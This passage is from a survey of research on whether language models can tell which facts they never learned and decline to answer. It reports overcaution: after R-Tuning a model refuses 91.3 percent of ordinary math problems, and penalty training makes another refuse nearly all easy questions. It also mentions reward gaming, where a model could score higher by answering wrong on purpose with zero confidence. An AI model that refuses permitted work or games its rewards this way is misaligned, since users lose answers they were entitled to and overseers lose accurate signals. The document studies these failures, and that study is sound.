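|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 11% | 19% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
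| TriviaQA | 10% | 17% | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 13% | 20% | 14.9% | 8.6% |

The extra caution didn't lower the models' scores. On Natural Questions with retrieved passages, the knowledgeless model scored 44.9 and the ordinary one 35.7. However, the abstention rates cover all questions, so they don't show how often a model abstained when the answer was missing.

Cohen and colleagues report scores for questions where the search missed the passage with the answer. The knowledgeless model did better there too, at 62.7 against 54.3. A score of 62.7 is surprisingly high for a model with almost no facts in its weights. Other passages may have contained the answer or strong hints, in which case the fact wasn't absent.

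The knowledgeless model also didn't always recognize when it needed to search. It should have needed to search for nearly every Natural Questions item, but it searched for only 56 percent of them. Even finding the right passage may not be enough, because the software can give "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, so the passage may appear to be about someone else.

The method also seems to work best when used from the start of training. Further training an ordinary model on text with placeholders lowered its accuracy from memory only from 34.1 to 28.5 percent.

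### Searching the training data

One can leave the facts in the weights and use a separate index of the training text to check whether it contained a given fact. This is possible only if the developers have published the data. Infini-gram counts exact occurrences of a phrase in a large collection of text, and OLMoTrace finds passages in the training data that share wording with a model's output.

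Gu and colleagues built such an index for nanochat, a family of small models with public training data. For each test question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents and searched them for the exact wording of the correct answer. Another language model then checked whether the surrounding text answered the question, to remove coincidental matches such as a document that mentioned the singer Rihanna but had nothing to do with the question. The index takes up 326 gigabytes, while the weights of the largest nanochat model they tested would need about 4.4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

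The search found support for 66.2 percent of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. The best model, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered only 28.3 percent of these supported questions correctly from memory. The smallest, with 561 million, answered about 1 percent correctly. In the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in over 50 documents as for those found in five or fewer. So the fact that an answer appears in the training data is weak evidence that a model can recall it.

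The absence of support was much more informative. When scored by exact wording, a model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 19.6 percent of supported questions correctly but only 0.8 percent of unsupported ones. If it had refused every unsupported question, it would have lost about 10 correct answers and avoided about 1,210 wrong ones, but about 80 percent of its remaining answers would still have been wrong.

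This probably overstates how well an empty search reveals a gap. Some unsupported questions have no stable answer, such as who won last year's college basketball championship, so a model would probably fail them whatever its training data contained. The search can also miss facts that are in the training data, because it checks only 100 documents per question and would overlook a document that gives the answer in different words.

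## Can training teach a model to flag what it never learned?

Most efforts to reduce false confidence leave the facts in the weights and train the model to flag when one is missing. Several of these methods cut wrong answers by more than half. They seem to work mainly by making better use of signals from pretraining, and they add little information about which facts the model learned.

Suppose a lab asks a model 10,000 questions and records which ones it gets wrong. That record holds at most 10,000 bits and covers only those questions. Training on it can teach the model to decline the questions it got wrong, but for facts outside the record, the model depends on traces it already had.

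### Training on refusals

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning, a 2024 method in which developers first find questions that a model answers wrongly, then train the model to answer them with a refusal such as "I don't know".

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labelled a training question unknown only if all 256 of the model's answers to it were wrong. Under this rule, a lucky guess can make a question count as known. A model that guessed at random 256 times per person would get the right birthday at least once for about half of the people.

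TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table compares TruthRL with R-Tuning, using average percentages over four sets of factual questions that the models answered from memory.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
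|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

R-Tuning cost each model more than a third of its right answers. TruthRL cost Llama almost none and Qwen about a sixth.

Over-refusal can spread to topics the model already handled well. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Before training, the model got 83 percent of the problems right. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3 percent and got 2.4 percent right. The TruthRL model declined 2.7 percent and got 84.6 percent right.

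Trained refusals can also fail to carry over to prompts that don't ask for them. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left the instruction out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

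### Its own limits, or questions that look hard?

A model that learns to refuse may be detecting gaps in its knowledge, or it may be reacting to obscure names and difficult wording. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions where its errors had little to do with the subject, and it usually refused new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28 percent of questions where a real association had produced a wrong answer, and 29.5 percent of questions it had answered correctly. So when the model had real associations with the subject, a refusal did not indicate that its answer would have been wrong.

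Wei and colleagues tested a variant of TruthRL that used more information about what the model didn't know. It gave a full point for declining any question the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This variant did slightly worse than plain TruthRL. With retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama's right answers exceeded its wrong ones by an average of 23.2 percentage points, compared with 25.6 for the plain version. The researchers think the labels marking questions as unknown went out of date as the model changed during training. Training on those labels may also have taught the model little about other questions.

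Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested more directly whether refusal training makes a model better at telling which of its answers are wrong. They compared trained models with the original model plus an outside filter that withholds doubtful answers, and set the filter so that both answered the same share of questions. Let $c$ be that share and $r_0$ the original model's error rate when it answers everything. The error rate among the answers given is then

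$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, and both methods answer 50. If 84 percent of the 50 declined questions would have been errors, declining removes 42 errors and leaves 18 among the 50 answers, an error rate of 36 percent. If training also improves the answers, with a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5 percentage points, the rate falls to 31 percent.

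The researchers found similar figures for TruthRL, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3 percent wrong. For the best filter, that share was 84.6 percent. This filter used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. For a simpler filter based on the probability of the answer's words, the share was only 59.5 percent. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall than the best filter because it had become better at answering, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1 percent.

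TruthRL's refusals picked out errors about as well as a semantic entropy filter that used only the original model's own answers. This is good evidence that the training made existing information easier to use and added little new information. The training is still useful because the trained model can decline immediately, while semantic entropy requires several answers to every question. At the same answer rates, 29.0 percent of R-Tuning's answers were wrong, compared with 23.6 percent for the original model with the filter.

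### Rewards that penalize confident errors

If tests reward guessing, a natural remedy is to make wrong answers cost more. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a chosen confidence level. A model whose answer has a probability $q$ of being right can expect

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

points for answering. This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60 percent chance loses 0.6. With $t$ at 90 percent, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the answer with an 80 percent chance loses a full point on average.

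Given an estimate of $q$, the formula shows when a model should answer, but it doesn't provide that estimate. For a fact that the training questions didn't cover, the model has to estimate $q$ from what its weights already store.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains a separate model for each wrong-answer penalty, up to 20 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 95 percent. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) train a single model to follow any threshold the user puts in the prompt. An earlier attempt by others failed, which they attribute to GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to each question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. With one right answer and three wrong ones, the rescaled rewards are about 1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, so the model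 can't learn what the threshold means.

He and colleagues removed the rescaling and gradually reduced the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the threshold rose from 10 to 90 percent, their 4-billion-parameter model declined more questions, from about 19 percent to about 49 percent. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent target.

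The method helped much less with obscure facts. On the SimpleQA Verified questions, a 30-billion-parameter model was right 8.3 percent of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, the accuracy of the answers it chose to give fell short of the threshold by an average of 36.8 percentage points across ten thresholds from 0 to 90 percent, compared with 37.2 for a model trained only to be accurate. This implies that those answers were right about 9 percent of the time, hardly more often than if it had picked questions at random. It made fewer errors, but only because it declined more questions. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often reflect missing facts, which limits how much confidence training can help.

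### When the model stops answering

Penalties can also lead a model to refuse nearly everything. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. They tested it on 500 other easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers made it answer anyway, it was right 94 to 97 percent of the time. The collapse didn't happen when they switched off the rewards for hard questions, so penalties on those questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones.

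A model that almost never answers rarely earns the rewards that would encourage it to answer again. Training usually pulls the model back towards its original version, but Che and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, this pull fades at the same rate as the reward signal. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps. *KARL* (2026) also reports early over-abstention and collapse with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. TruthRL used the same rewards without collapsing, possibly because answering everything didn't lose points on its training data.

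Che and colleagues' theory predicts no collapse if a model can adjust its willingness to answer each question separately. In the theory, collapse comes from controls that many questions share. Learned rules cause a similar problem when a pattern that holds for other people also determines the model's answer about Ivo.

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The model's reward is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for being right. Developers apply a threshold to $c$ only when the model is in use. Without the bonus, the model could score higher by giving wrong answers on purpose. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it reports a confidence of 0.3, but it earns 1 if it gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports zero confidence.

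With this method, the share of questions that the small model answered rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The researchers used a probe to read the model's confidence, so it isn't clear whether a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, changed the objective of text prediction itself. They added a token meaning "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the training target moves from the right token to the new one. The part that moves is

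$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{right}}$ is the probability the model gave to the right token and $p_{\text{max}}$ is the highest probability it gave to any token. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with 60 percent on "Germany" and 15 percent on "France". Then $\lambda$ is 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5 percent "France" and 37.5 percent "I don't know". If the model's top prediction is right, the target stays the same, and an extra penalty discourages use of the new token.

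The researchers trained Mistral 7B this way on a billion tokens. This table converts their results on PopQA into outcomes per 100 questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| Probability threshold | 20.6 | 11.3 | 68.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 20.4 | 9.3 | 70.3 |
| "I don't know" token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

The token removed about nine in ten wrong answers, but also about four in ten right ones. It did better than semantic entropy here, but on another set of factual statements the two were nearly equal, with 88.5 and 88.0 percent of given answers correct. The method failed in the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, which lost much of their ability to answer correctly.

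This method needs no labelled questions, so it can draw on far more examples of failure than R-Tuning. But a wrong prediction in ordinary text doesn't always mean the model lacks a fact, because many sentences could continue in several ways. The objective treats these errors like any others. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the objective mainly to names and similar tokens.

They also suggest using it from the start of pretraining. This might add information about particular facts, because the target would depend on whether the model had already learned each fact when it appeared. However, the same example also teaches the fact, so what the model learns about not knowing it may soon be out of date. A fact that never appears in the text provides no example, so the model would have to recognize it as missing by its resemblance to other facts.

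### Uncertainty estimators

Another approach adds a separate estimate of how reliable the model's answers are, without changing the answers themselves. Epistemic neural networks, which Ian Osband and colleagues proposed in 2021, take a random number $z$ as well as the usual input. Training pushes the outputs for different values of $z$ to agree where the data determine the answer, so disagreement on an input indicates that the data don't determine its answer. A small network attached to a large one can produce this variation with much less computation than training many separate models.

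Such an estimator could in principle add the instance-level trace that the other methods lack, though this trace would use memory like any other. If the estimator trained on the same text as the model, its outputs for different values of $z$ would agree on Ana's language, because the text gave it, and might disagree on Ivo's. But if every value of $z$ leads to the same rule, the outputs will all be Spanish for Ivo, and their agreement will look like knowledge. An estimator trained only afterwards, on a few thousand questions, has no access to what the original text contained.

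Probes are simpler because they need a set of answers marked right or wrong and a single round of fitting, and they add very little computation to each answer. Zhang and colleagues first trained models purely for accuracy, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same answer rates, 26.0 percent of the answers this method gave were wrong, compared with 26.9 percent for the standard version of TruthRL. Across 27 comparisons with the standard version and two others that used different rewards for abstaining, the probe method had the lower error rate in 17.

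The probe also lets developers choose how cautious the model should be by changing a threshold, though this only moves the model along its existing trade-off. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining required retraining and usually had little effect. In eight of nine settings, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards.

Zhang and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy made it right more often, but on two of the three question sets its token probabilities and semantic entropy became clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe fitted again after the training held up much better, so the information was still in the activations even though the output no longer reflected it as well. This result complicates an argument by Mason and Anand, who suggest that token probabilities are harder to distort than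 written statements of confidence because ordinary training can't change them separately from correctness.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Some of the most striking gains come from tests of a different problem. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters favoured starting an answer over starting a refusal. They traced this preference to typically about 5 percent of each network's components. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, while others in later layers pushed towards refusal, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

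A small classifier that used these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference, and it reduced unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5. However, the unanswerable questions in these tests either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the needed information. A model can detect both problems from the prompt, without any record of its training.

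The same limit applies to *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026). Aggarwal asked 12 leading models to predict short-term share prices, which are close to a coin flip. The models could give a forecast, search the web or decline. They gave a forecast 6.5 percent of the time when they saw only the question and 54 percent of the time when it came with a panel of market indicators. In a separate experiment, an invented panel had almost the same effect as a real one (36.8 compared with 37.6 percent). The models could judge whether a question was predictable but often didn't apply that judgment. When Aggarwal asked them to classify the questions first, they called 90 percent unpredictable and then gave forecasts for only 0.4 percent of those.

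Aggarwal then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The fine-tuned model gave no forecasts on the 40 original share-price cases, with or without the panel.

The model might have learned only to decline questions about the future, so Aggarwal built a control set of 240 questions that varied tense and answerability separately. It included 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Another 54 were unanswerable questions about the present, such as what a die shows when someone has already rolled and covered it. The model declined none of the 48 and all of the 54, so it wasn't relying on tense. It could still have relied on words such as "fair" and "covered", which often appeared in the unanswerable questions.

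This experiment concerns what nobody can know, not what the model failed to learn. A question's wording can reveal that a die is hidden, but nothing in a question about Ivo's language reveals that the training text left it out. Even for hidden dice, the training often failed when the required answer format left no room for reasoning. In that format, the model and a second one trained the same way declined only 20 to 28 percent of the unanswerable questions about the present.
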